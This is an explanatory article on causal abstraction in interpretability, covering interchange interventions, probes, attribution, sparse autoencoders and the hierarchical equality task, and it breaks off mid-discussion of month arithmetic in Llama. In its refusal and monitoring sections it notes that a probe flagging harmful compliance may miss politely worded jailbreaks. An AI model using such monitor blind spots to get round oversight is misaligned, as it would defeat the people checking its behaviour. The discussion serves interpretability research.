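# Causal Abstraction in Neural Network Interpretability: Variables, Alignments, Interventions and the Limits of Post-Hoc Analysis

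## What it means to give a causal explanation of a neural network

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a trained neural network carries out a simple procedure that a person can write down. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by what happens inside it, and it takes its main ideas from the mathematics of causation. A researcher proposes a procedure, names the part of the network that should do each step, makes matching changes to the procedure and the network, and checks whether those changes have the same effects.

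Correct answers alone don't show how a network computes them. There are several ways to add three numbers, and a network that always gets the sum right could be using any of them. Which one it uses hardly matters for addition, but the method matters more when we ask whether a model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy, two questions that the Stanford AI Lab lists in an introductory post on causal abstraction. The answers to those questions depend partly on what the model does with inputs that nobody has tried yet.

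### A network is already a causal model

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, its activations, with one number for each unit or "neuron". The first layer holds the input. To get any later layer, the network multiplies the activations of the layer before by fixed coefficients (the weights), adds a constant to each result (the bias) and applies a simple non-linear function. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes the step from layer $l-1$ to layer $l$ as

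$$a^{(l)} = \sigma^{(l)}\left(W^{(l)}a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

where $a$ stands for the activations, $W$ for the weights, $b$ for the biases and $\sigma$ for the non-linear function. A common choice of $\sigma$, known as ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts the weights and biases. Once training ends they are the same for every input, and only the activations vary.

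The Stanford post works with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The network has three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3, between the inputs and a single output. Many settings of the weights produce the correct sum. In one of them, Network A, L1 = z, L2 = x, L3 = x + y, and the output is L1 + L3. The weight from L2 to the output is zero, so L2's copy of x does not affect the output. On the input (1, 3, 5), the hidden activations are 5, 1 and 4, and the output is 9.

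A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from the values of its direct causes, called its parents. Exogenous variables have no parents and get their values from outside the model. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window, where there is light in the room if either bulb is on or light comes in from outside.

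An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. In the room, unscrewing the first bulb is an intervention that sets "first bulb burns" to false. Whatever used to determine that bulb's state no longer affects it, while the equation for the light in the room works as before. Finding the bulb dark is different, because in a real house a dark bulb may be a sign of a power cut, which would leave the other bulb dark as well. Unscrewing the bulb gives no such evidence about the power. The notation for an intervention, do(X = x), comes from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who sorted causal questions into three levels according to whether they concern seeing, doing or imagining what would have happened otherwise.

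A neural network fits this description. Its inputs are the exogenous variables and its activations are the other variables. A neuron's parents are the neurons that feed into it, and its weights, bias and non-linear function make up its equation. Bleher spells out this mapping, and *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) had already taken the same view of networks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate when a researcher disables one of their layers, applies it to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In a transformer, an activation at one position in the text can have parents only at that position or earlier ones. Erik, who compared several methods of this family in a post on the Alignment Forum, regards the difference between a fixed computational graph and a deterministic causal model without loops as one of terminology.

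Overwriting an activation in the middle of a run is therefore an intervention in the exact sense. A constant replaces the neuron's equation, and the network computes everything downstream from the new value. Setting L3 to 0 in Network A while it processes (1, 3, 5) lowers the output from 9 to 5.

A neural network is a causal model of its own arithmetic. *The Hydra Effect* explicitly sets aside the idea that networks also form causal models of their training data or learn to reason about causes. For example, a network trained on medical records is such a model whether or not it has learned anything about disease.

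### The high-level model and the swap

In one sense, the equations that define a neural network are already a full causal explanation of it. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) agree but argue that such an explanation gives people no understanding of the principles at work. They want a second causal model, called the high-level model, that stands in for the network and is small enough to read.

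For the adder, the Stanford post proposes a high-level model that computes S1 = x + y, keeps the third number as w = z, and returns S2 = S1 + w. The hypothesis also needs an alignment, which pairs each high-level variable with a part of the network. (This is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.) Here S1 is paired with L3 and w with L1, leaving L2 unpaired.

To test the pairing of S1 with L3, a researcher picks a base input for the model to process and a source input to supply a replacement value. Suppose the base is (1, 3, 5) and the source is (4, 5, 6). S1 is 9 on the source, so the researcher runs the high-level model on the base with S1 fixed at 9, and it returns 9 + 5 = 14. This operation is called an interchange intervention. The researcher then does the same in the network by recording the value of L3 on the source and substituting it for L3 while running the network on the base.

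The output 14 is informative because it is not the correct sum for either input. We would not expect a network to produce it unless L3 carries the sum of the first two numbers and the output depends on L3 as the hypothesis claims. Network A does produce it. Suppose Network B instead passes its inputs along, with L1 = x, L2 = y and L3 = z, and adds all three at the output. Both networks add perfectly, but the swap distinguishes them.

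| | Base (1, 3, 5) | Source (4, 5, 6) | Base with the source's value swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level model, S1 swapped | S1 = 4, output 9 | S1 = 9, output 15 | S1 = 9, output 14 |
| Network A, L3 swapped | L3 = 4, output 9 | L3 = 9, output 15 | L3 = 9, output 14 |
| Network B, L3 swapped | L3 = 5, output 9 | L3 = 6, output 15 | L3 = 6, output 10 |

One successful swap is only some evidence that L3 plays the causal role of S1. With single-digit numbers, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source inputs, few enough to test them all, and a match on every pair establishes the claim. The same procedure tests L1 against w. It can also show that a neuron plays no part. For example, swapping L2 in Network A never changes the output.

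The hypothesis fails for Network B because of that particular alignment. The network's output of 10 is what the high-level model returns when w, rather than S1, takes its value from the source (4 + 6), so L3 plays the role of w in Network B. If S1 is aligned with L1 and L2 together, the swap gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 and the hypothesis passes. No hidden neuron in Network B ever holds x + y, but the high-level model is still accurate because the output depends on L1 and L2 only through their sum. A successful abstraction is a claim about what follows from interventions, which is somewhat looser than the everyday statement that the network "first works out x + y".

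In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) informally describe abstraction as two routes to the same result. An intervention on the network sets the neurons belonging to some high-level variable. We can carry it out in the network and translate the resulting state into high-level terms, or we can translate the intervention first and carry it out in the high-level model. If both routes always end in the same high-level state, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network.

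### Where the theory came from

The theory began outside AI. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues asked when two models of one system, such as a gas described by its molecules and by its temperature and pressure, agree about the effects of interventions. They called this relation an exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern found it too permissive, since a convenient choice of probabilities, or of which interventions to match, could make quite different models count as equivalent. They proposed a series of stricter definitions ending in constructive abstraction, where each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extended the work to models that match imperfectly. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested whether BERT, an early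 transformer language model, followed a small algorithm for entailment and negation by swapping its internal vectors between examples. They ran about 7 million swaps at one location, one for each pair of examples in their dataset, and found partial evidence that it did, with agreement on several subsets, the largest containing 98 of the 2,678 examples. They called their method "not yet formally grounded". Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) grounded it in constructive abstraction in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The general theory, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2025. It covers quantities that spread over overlapping sets of neurons, and it describes eleven existing interpretability methods in one set of definitions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still treats constructive abstraction as perhaps the paradigmatic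 notion and as especially useful for AI models.

### Reading, overwriting and changing the weights

Researchers have more direct access to neural networks than most scientists have to what they study. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that researchers can measure and set every low-level variable in a network with perfect precision, which they cannot do with weather, brains or economies. Geiger and colleagues had already ruled out hidden causes, the standard worry when drawing causal conclusions from data, arguing in 2021 that a network is a closed system. *The Hydra Effect* adds that experimenters can quickly chain as many interventions as they like and read all the variables at once.

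It is hard to know what an intervention on a network has set. We can put exactly the number 9 into L3, but whether this sets "the sum of the first two numbers" to 9 is a separate question, and the answer is rarely obvious in a large network. Apart from the inputs and outputs, a language model's variables have no meanings attached, and researchers disagree on whether the right unit is a neuron, a group of neurons or a direction that cuts across many of them. *The Hydra Effect* uses whole layers and acknowledges that this is probably too coarse. Bleher writes, "Any assignment of semantics is necessarily ours," and gives the example of a task about the signs of x and y. A neuron that computes ReLU(x) seems to represent one thing and a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y) a mixture, but rotating the axes can reverse this interpretation.

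Rubenstein and colleagues describe the same difficulty in research on cholesterol. Researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol, and some trials found that a higher total reduced heart disease while others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets could raise the total equally but affect the patient in opposite ways, so "raise total cholesterol" did not specify an intervention. The sum of L1 and L2 in Network B does not have this problem, because the output is the same whether the two neurons hold 4 and 5 or 9 and 0. If the output counted L2 twice, "set the sum to 9" would be ambiguous in the same way.

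What researchers can learn also depends on the kind of access they use. If they only observed Network A after training, recording its activations and looking for patterns, they would find that L2 always matches the first input, but they couldn't tell from this that the output doesn't depend on L2. They can discover this with an activation intervention, in which they overwrite L2 during a run without changing the weights and see that the output stays the same.

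A weight-changing intervention alters the network itself. If the weight from L2 to the output is raised from 0 to 1, Network A outputs 10 for the input (1, 3, 5). This replaces one equation with another, whereas an activation intervention replaces an equation with a constant for a single run. Researchers can change weights by hand or by training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses interchange interventions as a training signal to make the network follow a high-level model chosen in advance. The Stanford post contrasts this freedom to change the network with having to understand a large model that can't be changed. However, the results describe the altered network, and applying them to the original requires a further argument.

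A post-hoc method is applied after training and leaves the network's weights fixed. It may only observe activations, or it may also intervene on them. The claim that post-hoc methods cannot intervene in the way causal analysis requires is true, by definition, only of methods that just observe. Methods that overwrite activations do intervene, because an intervention is defined as replacing an equation with a constant. A critic of these methods has to argue more specifically that the overwritten activations did not set the variable the researcher had in mind, or that the question was about a network with different weights.

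## What can be concluded without intervening

Observing a network is easy, and many of the best-known interpretability tools do little else. Whether observation can establish a claim depends on where the claim falls among Pearl's three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining what would have happened otherwise). Evidence from one level does not support claims at the level above it.

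### Three questions about refusal

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the levels with refusal. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets around this training. Let $h$ be the activations at some layer, and let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses a prompt and 0 if it complies.

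Refusal is associated with $h$ if $h$ helps to predict it, that is, if $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. Refusal is then decodable from that layer, meaning that someone who reads the activations can tell better than chance whether the model will refuse. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent vocabulary, and that detection might leave a trace in $h$ and lead to refusal by a different route.

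To test the effect of intervening, the researcher overwrites $h$ with another value $\tilde{h}$ and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, since overwriting another part of the network might have worked as well, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak.

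The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse one particular prompt, $x_0$, that it complied with despite its training. If the researcher finds activations $\tilde{h}$ that would have led to a refusal, the resulting claim applies only to that run.

Joshi and colleagues think that interpretability research rarely reaches the counterfactual level. Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps: infer the background conditions from what actually happened, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. On Joshi and colleagues' view, overwriting an activation performs only the second step. This seems too strict for a network's own activations. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) takes the background conditions of a deterministic network to be the input, plus any randomness from outside.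 A researcher who has kept the prompt and the random seed therefore has all of them, and can compute the counterfactual exactly by rerunning the prompt with $h$ overwritten. Questions about concepts remain difficult. For example, "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" has no answer until we know which activations amount to recognising harm.

### Estimands and identifiability

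An estimand is the quantity whose exact value would answer a question. How well $h$ predicts refusal is one estimand, and how much the refusal rate changes when we overwrite $h$ is another, so even a very precise estimate of the first is not an estimate of the second.

An estimand is identifiable if the evidence leaves only one possible value for it. Suppose Network A, the adder in which L1 = z and L3 = x + y, has an extra hidden neuron, L4, that also holds x + y. If the output is L1 + $a$·L3 + $b$·L4, the network adds correctly whenever $a + b = 1$. Whether it relies on L3, on L4 or on both is not identifiable from activations and outputs alone, because L3 and L4 are always equal.

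Suppose the estimand is the change in the output when L3 is set to 0 on the input (1, 3, 5). The change is −4 if $a = 1$, −2 if $a = 0.5$ and 0 if $a = 0$. Recording more sums will never distinguish these values of $a$, but we can find $a$ with a single intervention by overwriting L3 with 0 and dividing the fall in the output by 4.

Joshi and colleagues use "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot separate, such as all the pairs with $a + b = 1$. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

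### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. In a hypothetical case from Joshi and colleagues, a linear probe on layer 12 predicts the sentiment of a text with 92% accuracy. This shows that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12. It doesn't show whether the network uses that information, since a probe for x would be perfectly accurate even on L2, the idle neuron in Network A.

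Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the information that probes can find in its activations. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property of each word, then used a projection to remove the directions the probe relied on. If $W$ holds the probe's weights and $h$ is an activation vector, the projection $P$ satisfies $WPh = 0$, so the probe's output no longer depends on $h$. They repeated this with new probes, each trained on the projected activations, until the latest probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the projected activations to the part of BERT that predicts words and measured how many words it still got right.

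Erasing anything may do damage, so they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. In a further check, they gave the correct label back to the model and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to account for the damage. The percentages below are for the last layer, with the words visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
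|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.34 (31.76) | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.50 (13.22) | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.00 (11.44) | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Named entities | 93.53 (86.09) | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of phrase | 85.12 (59.25) | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of phrase | 83.09 (58.51) | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

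Coarse part-of-speech labels are the clearest case. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with fewer than 5 for removing random directions, and restoring the labels brought accuracy fully back. (Joshi and colleagues say in an appendix that removing part-of-speech information had minimal effect on BERT, which these figures contradict.) Much of the loss was on grammatical words. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the target word hidden, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

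A probe can easily read phrase boundaries, yet the model's word-prediction accuracy rose slightly when they were removed from the last layer. Removing dependency information lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions was almost as destructive, so the drop is much weaker evidence than its size suggests. Elazar and colleagues still count dependency information as important for word prediction. Across the six properties, they found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage done by removal, though six data points could reveal only a strong one.

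"Not used" here means not used at the last layer. When the target word was hidden, erasing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did matter somewhat. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and probes on later layers could sometimes read a property that had been erased earlier. It may also remove other information that goes along with the property. For these reasons, Elazar and colleagues advise caution about causal readings of their results. Still, amnesic probing is an activation intervention because it overwrites activations, and its causal evidence comes from erasing the directions found by the probes.

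### Gradients

Attribution methods give each input or neuron a score for its contribution to an output. Many start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one quantity moves slightly while the others at the same layer stay put. Joshi and colleagues file attribution under association. It is better described as a mixed case, because a gradient comes from the network's equations and not from patterns in recorded data. For an output $y$ and an activation $a_i$, the gradient is the effect of a very small intervention, divided by its size:

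$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{y(do(a_i := a_i + \varepsilon)) - y}{\varepsilon}$$

In Network A, the gradient of the output is 0 with respect to L2 and 1 with respect to L3, which leads to the same conclusion about both neurons as overwriting them would. Karimi notes that some researchers interpret attribution scores as estimates of local causal effects and cites *Neural Network Attributions* as an example.

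"Local" is an important qualification. Suppose the output is ReLU($a$ − 10) and $a$ is currently 4. The gradient is 0, but setting $a$ to 12 would raise the output from 0 to 2. Integrated gradients, a popular attribution method, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $a'$ to the actual activations $a$:

$$IG_i = (a_i - a'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}\big(a' + t(a - a')\big)\,dt$$

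If only one neuron differs between the baseline and the actual activations, its score is exactly the causal effect of setting that neuron to its baseline value. If several differ, their scores add up to the effect of changing them all together, but a neuron's score need not equal the effect of changing it alone. For example, if the output is ReLU($a + b$ − 1), both neurons are at 1 and both baselines are 0, then the output is 1 and each neuron gets a score of ½. Setting either neuron to 0 alone reduces the output to 0, which is an effect of 1. Both values are correct because they measure different quantities, the neuron's share of the joint effect and the effect of changing it alone.

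A score on one input is also weak evidence of how the network behaves in general. Some attribution methods fail more basic tests. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most, stayed much the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. In the talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) said that probes, visualisations and "certain types of feature attributions" would not identify mechanisms. This does not exclude other types of attribution, and the single-neuron case above is a reason not to exclude them all.

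### Features that come with descriptions

Researchers can use a probe only to look for properties they have already thought of, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can give them new candidate properties. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to reproduce the activations of the network they are studying, after passing them through a very wide hidden layer where only a few units may be active at once. Researchers hope that each of these units, or features, will respond to one recognisable thing.

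SAEs often produce tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers use a language model to label them. The model takes passages that activate a feature and generates a description of it. In one common test of the description, researchers give a language model passages with some words marked, and it uses the description to predict whether these are the words that activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

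A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, which is an association between a text and a feature. It does not by itself show that the network has learned something worth describing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on copies of the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) in which random numbers replaced the trained weights. As a control, they gave every word a new random vector each time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation inside the network.

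In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, and Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on one-layer transformers in which the two could be distinguished by their scores.

One explanation for why features in a random network can be described is that text already has the sparse structure an SAE is trained to find. Any given passage contains only a few of the many things that a text could contain. Write the input as $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where $z$ is a long list that is mostly zeros and $D$ maps it into fewer dimensions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $WDz$ plus noise, so the same sparse list is now encoded by $WD$ instead of $D$, and an SAE may still be able to recover it. Heap and colleagues found some support for this idea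 in toy models, and some for the idea that random networks make their inputs even sparser. They leave open which matters more in transformers.

In the random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one word or a handful of words, whereas in the trained networks they became less tied to single words in the later layers. The trained networks therefore did contain something extra that the description scores did not measure. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. They tested one family of models and sampled 100 features from each SAE, but that is enough to show that a high average score is evidence of learned computation only if a random network scores clearly lower.

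SAEs have an identifiability problem too. If an encoder $r$ and a decoder $q$ reproduce the activations, then for any invertible function $g$ the pair $g^{-1} \circ r$ and $q \circ g$ reproduces them equally well, with the features mixed differently. The preference for sparse features narrows the choice, but Joshi and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee a single answer. To claim that the network computes with a particular feature, a researcher has to change that feature and observe the effect.

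### How papers word their claims

Researchers often report such results in causal language. "The model encodes sentiment" can mean that a probe can read sentiment from the activations, or that the model uses sentiment in its computation. Joshi and colleagues compared wording with method in 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that in 53.5% of them the wording could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supports. The figure falls to 47% if one excuses conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

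Language models did most of the annotation behind these numbers and agreed with one another only moderately. The coding scheme treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim and "may encode" as a less firm version of the same claim, which is a harsh reading of ordinary scientific prose. Joshi and colleagues say the result measures how readers could misunderstand the papers and should not count as evidence against the papers' findings.

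*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) reports an audit of whether papers state the conditions under which their evidence would establish their causal claims. For example, researchers who overwrite a few components and conclude that these form the circuit for a task are assuming that no other components contribute and that the overwriting didn't activate a normally dormant pathway. Researchers who explain behaviour by SAE features are assuming that those features are the network's real units. Lin and Liu describe an experiment by Leask and colleagues that casts doubt on this last assumption. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

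Lin and Liu started with ten papers they had picked themselves. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed such assumptions in part. Five treated a validation score as causal support without separating the two, and another three did so partially. Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, none of which had a section on identification assumptions either. They counted 19 papers that substituted a validation score for an identification argument under a strict rule for settling disagreements and 26 under a permissive one, and they warn that the exact figures depend on the coding rules.

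The result of zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The first ten papers are better evidence because the coder searched their main text, but there was only one coder and the sample was hand-picked. Lin and Liu say that the audit cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is. Their argument doesn't depend on the counts, since a causal claim needs its assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs.

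All three causal abstraction papers in the larger sample were also counted as substituting a validation score for an identification argument. Lin and Liu argue that a network and a high-level model may agree under interchange interventions because the search for an alignment found a spurious one. They propose disclosure as the remedy, with authors stating in the abstract whether a claim is causal, listing their assumptions, testing at least one of them and explaining what would change if it failed.

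Karimi argues that a causal model is both necessary and sufficient for explaining AI systems. However, he defines a correct explanation as one that matches the true causal model, so sufficiency follows almost directly from the definition. Someone who wants an explanation for a narrower purpose need not accept that definition.

### When prediction is enough

Many uses of a probe need no causal claim. Suppose a company wants to flag conversations in which its model is about to comply with a harmful request. The estimand is the probe's accuracy on such conversations, which the company can estimate from similar conversations held out of the probe's training data. This estimate does not depend on whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Lin and Liu answer the related objection that interpretability is engineering, not causal science, by saying that their rule applies only to papers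 that use causal language.

Joshi and colleagues discuss a broader version of the pragmatic view, which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues. On this view, researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their ultimate goal and judge methods by how well they do on those tasks. This avoids rewarding a method for a good description score that a random network could match.

The defence is weakest when the inputs change. Suppose nearly all the harmful requests in the probe's training data were blunt, so the probe learned to detect violent vocabulary. It will do well on similar requests but may miss a politely worded jailbreak. We cannot tell from its accuracy on the original data whether it detects vocabulary or harm, because the two agree on that data, much as L3 and L4 did in the adder. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which probes, including some built on SAE features, failed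 on inputs that differed from their training data.

Testing the probe on different inputs requires no theory of causation, and Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing partly solves the problem. They also say that nobody has yet checked whether their own framework can predict failures in advance. In their refusal example, even a successful intervention doesn't justify any conclusion about new jailbreaks. But a general instruction to test on different inputs doesn't specify which ones, and a causal hypothesis helps us choose them. If we suspect that the probe responds to vocabulary, we can start with polite harmful requests and violent but harmless ones.

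The pragmatic defence also fails when someone wants to control the model and not just monitor it, because a probe's accuracy does not estimate the effect of pushing activations along the probe's direction. Pushing along a direction that predicts refusal very well may have little effect on refusal. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which accurate probes gave directions that did not reliably change behaviour.

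## Choosing the causal variables and stating the hypothesis

To test a causal claim by intervening, a researcher needs to predict what the intervention will do. The claim "the network works out whether two pairs match" is too vague for that. The researcher can make a prediction from a high-level model that specifies its variables and each variable's possible values, parents and equation.

### Three algorithms for one task

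The usual example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the correct output is the truth value of

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$$

The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on this task and compared three algorithms the networks might be using. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives all three in full.

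| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Possible values | Parents | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | L: whether x1 = x2; R: whether x3 = x4 | true, false | L: x1, x2; R: x3, x4 | whether L = R |
| Left equality | L: whether x1 = x2 | true, false | x1, x2 | whether L = (x3 = x4) |
| First argument | F: a copy of x1 | any object | x1 | whether (F = x2) = (x3 = x4) |

All three algorithms give the right answer on every input, but they differ in what an intervention can change. F always equals x1 when nobody intervenes, but an intervention can give F the source's first object while x1 keeps the base's. The output then depends on F.

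The hypothesis also specifies each variable's possible values. L has only two, which implies that the activations for the pair (3, 3) could replace those for (7, 7) without affecting the output. F has one value for each object, so on that hypothesis it matters which object the activations came from. In their general theory, Geiger and colleagues use this task to show how a network reduces to a small algorithm. They ignore the neurons that belong to no variable, group the rest by variable, and then group the continuous activations into symbolic values such as "true" and "false".

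### Choosing pairs that separate the rivals

Suppose the base is (3, 3, 5, 5) and the source is (7, 7, 1, 2), with numbers standing for objects. Swapping in the source's L leaves L true because the source's left pair also matches. The base's right pair matches too, so the algorithm returns "true". Swapping in the source's F instead changes the left comparison to 7 = 3, which is false, so the algorithm returns "false". If a researcher swaps some of the network's activations between these inputs and the network outputs "false", those activations don't carry L.

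An output of "true" would be less informative, because the base's own answer is "true" and the network would also output "true" if the swapped activations had no effect. A researcher needs further pairs to rule this out. The table shows the predicted output for three pairs under each hypothesis about the swapped activations.

| Base | Source | No effect | Left equality | Right equality | First argument | Final answer |
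|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 5, 5) | (7, 7, 1, 2) | true | true | false | false | false |
| (3, 4, 5, 5) | (7, 7, 1, 2) | false | true | true | false | false |
| (3, 4, 5, 5) | (4, 6, 1, 1) | false | false | false | true | false |

No two hypotheses make the same three predictions, so these pairs are enough to separate all five, while even a million badly chosen pairs might not be. In the experiments, each object is a random vector, so the source's first object almost never equals the base's second. Swapping F therefore makes the left pair unequal nearly every time, whereas swapping L does so only if the source's left pair is unequal. L and F make different predictions only when the source's left pair matches, which would almost never happen if the researcher drew all four objects independently. Sutter and colleagues generate their data so that each pair of objects matches half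 the time, so about half of their base-source pairs can separate L from F.

Swapping L cannot distinguish "both equalities" from "left equality", whichever pairs are used, because the two algorithms always predict the same result for these swaps. "Both equalities" is the stronger claim because it makes every prediction that "left equality" makes and also predicts the results of swapping R. Only a swap involving R can therefore refute "both equalities" without also refuting "left equality".

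Geiger and colleagues scored the algorithms by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. They found the activations to swap with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions in activation space that behave most like a given variable. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the best alignments scored 1.00 for both equalities, 0.90 for left equality and 0.52 for the first argument, where chance is about 0.50. The network evidently computes the equalities and does not just pass the first object along. The 0.90 is unexpectedly low, since any alignment that works for left equality in the first algorithm should also work in the second. It probably reflects an imperfect search, and both algorithms reached 0.99 in a network twice as wide.

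A variable can also pass the test and still be a poor description of what the network stores. Geiger and colleagues examined a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A true-or-false variable for whether one word entails the other had an IIA of 1.00. But within the directions aligned with that variable, they could swap the identity of one word on its own, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The directions therefore stored the identities of the two words, not a single record of entailment. The same check on the equality network scored 0.51, so its record of whether two objects match doesn't contain a separable record of the first object. They found this difference only because they tested a finer-grained hypothesis after the first one had succeeded.

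### The objection that variables are subjective

Causal inference starts from a list of variables but provides no procedure for choosing them. Some researchers conclude that the choice is a subjective judgement, made before causal inference begins, which causal inference cannot validate. They draw on an older argument from medicine and statistics. In 2016 the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued that we can't coherently ask whether obesity causes death until we specify an intervention on obesity, including how it would work and over what period. The statistician David Freedman had made a related point in 1991 about John Snow, who showed in 1854 that cholera spreads through water. Freedman argued that no statistical model could have replaced Snow's work going door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water.

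On this view, a claim such as "this component makes the model truthful" has the same weakness as the question about obesity, because nobody has said what it would mean to set truthfulness to a given value. "Helpfulness" and "helpfulness that creates no legal risk for the provider" are different variables, and researchers have no formula for choosing which one to study. The critics want researchers to define each variable in plain language, have people check the definition against many samples, and publish the labelling procedure with the code.

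A choice of variables still has consequences that interventions can show to be false. The mathematics did not require Geiger and colleagues to consider L or F, but the two choices predicted different outputs, and the network's outputs matched the predictions from L. A researcher who preferred F for subjective reasons would have had to give it up as an account of that layer.

This answers the claim that causal methods can't help at all, but much of the objection still holds. A test can only compare hypotheses that somebody has proposed, and the best one may not be among them. The comparison also means little unless the permitted alignments are limited, since Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted alignment can fit any algorithm to any network. Finally, to predict the result of a swap, the researcher has to know the variable's value on the source input.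 This is easy when the variable is whether two numbers are equal, but for truthfulness somebody has to label the inputs. If those labels track confidence or politeness instead, a high IIA is evidence about that, not about truthfulness. Publishing and checking the labels is therefore most important for the concepts that matter most to safety, and least important for arithmetic, where most of the successful examples come from.

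The theory of causal abstraction does not require random noise, so it can be applied to neural networks, whose inputs completely determine their activations. A narrower complaint is that structural causal models need such noise, but Sutter and colleagues define an algorithm as a deterministic causal model, and Beckers and Halpern's definitions cover models with and without randomness.

### How Llama adds months

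In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) compared rival variables in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta that was not trained specifically for the task they studied. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays in a circle, like the numbers on a clock face. This suggested that the model might answer by moving six steps round the circle from August to February. Alternatively, it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 into February.

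The second hypothesis, written as a high-level model, has these main steps, where $n$ is the number of months to add and $c$ is the starting month:

$$K = \text{number}(c), \qquad S = n + K, \qquad \text{answer} = \text{month}(S \bmod 12)$$

The 12 becomes 7 for weekdays and 24 for hours, and the last step disappears for ordinary addition. The crucial variable is S, the sum before the model wraps it round, and the circle hypothesis has no such variable.

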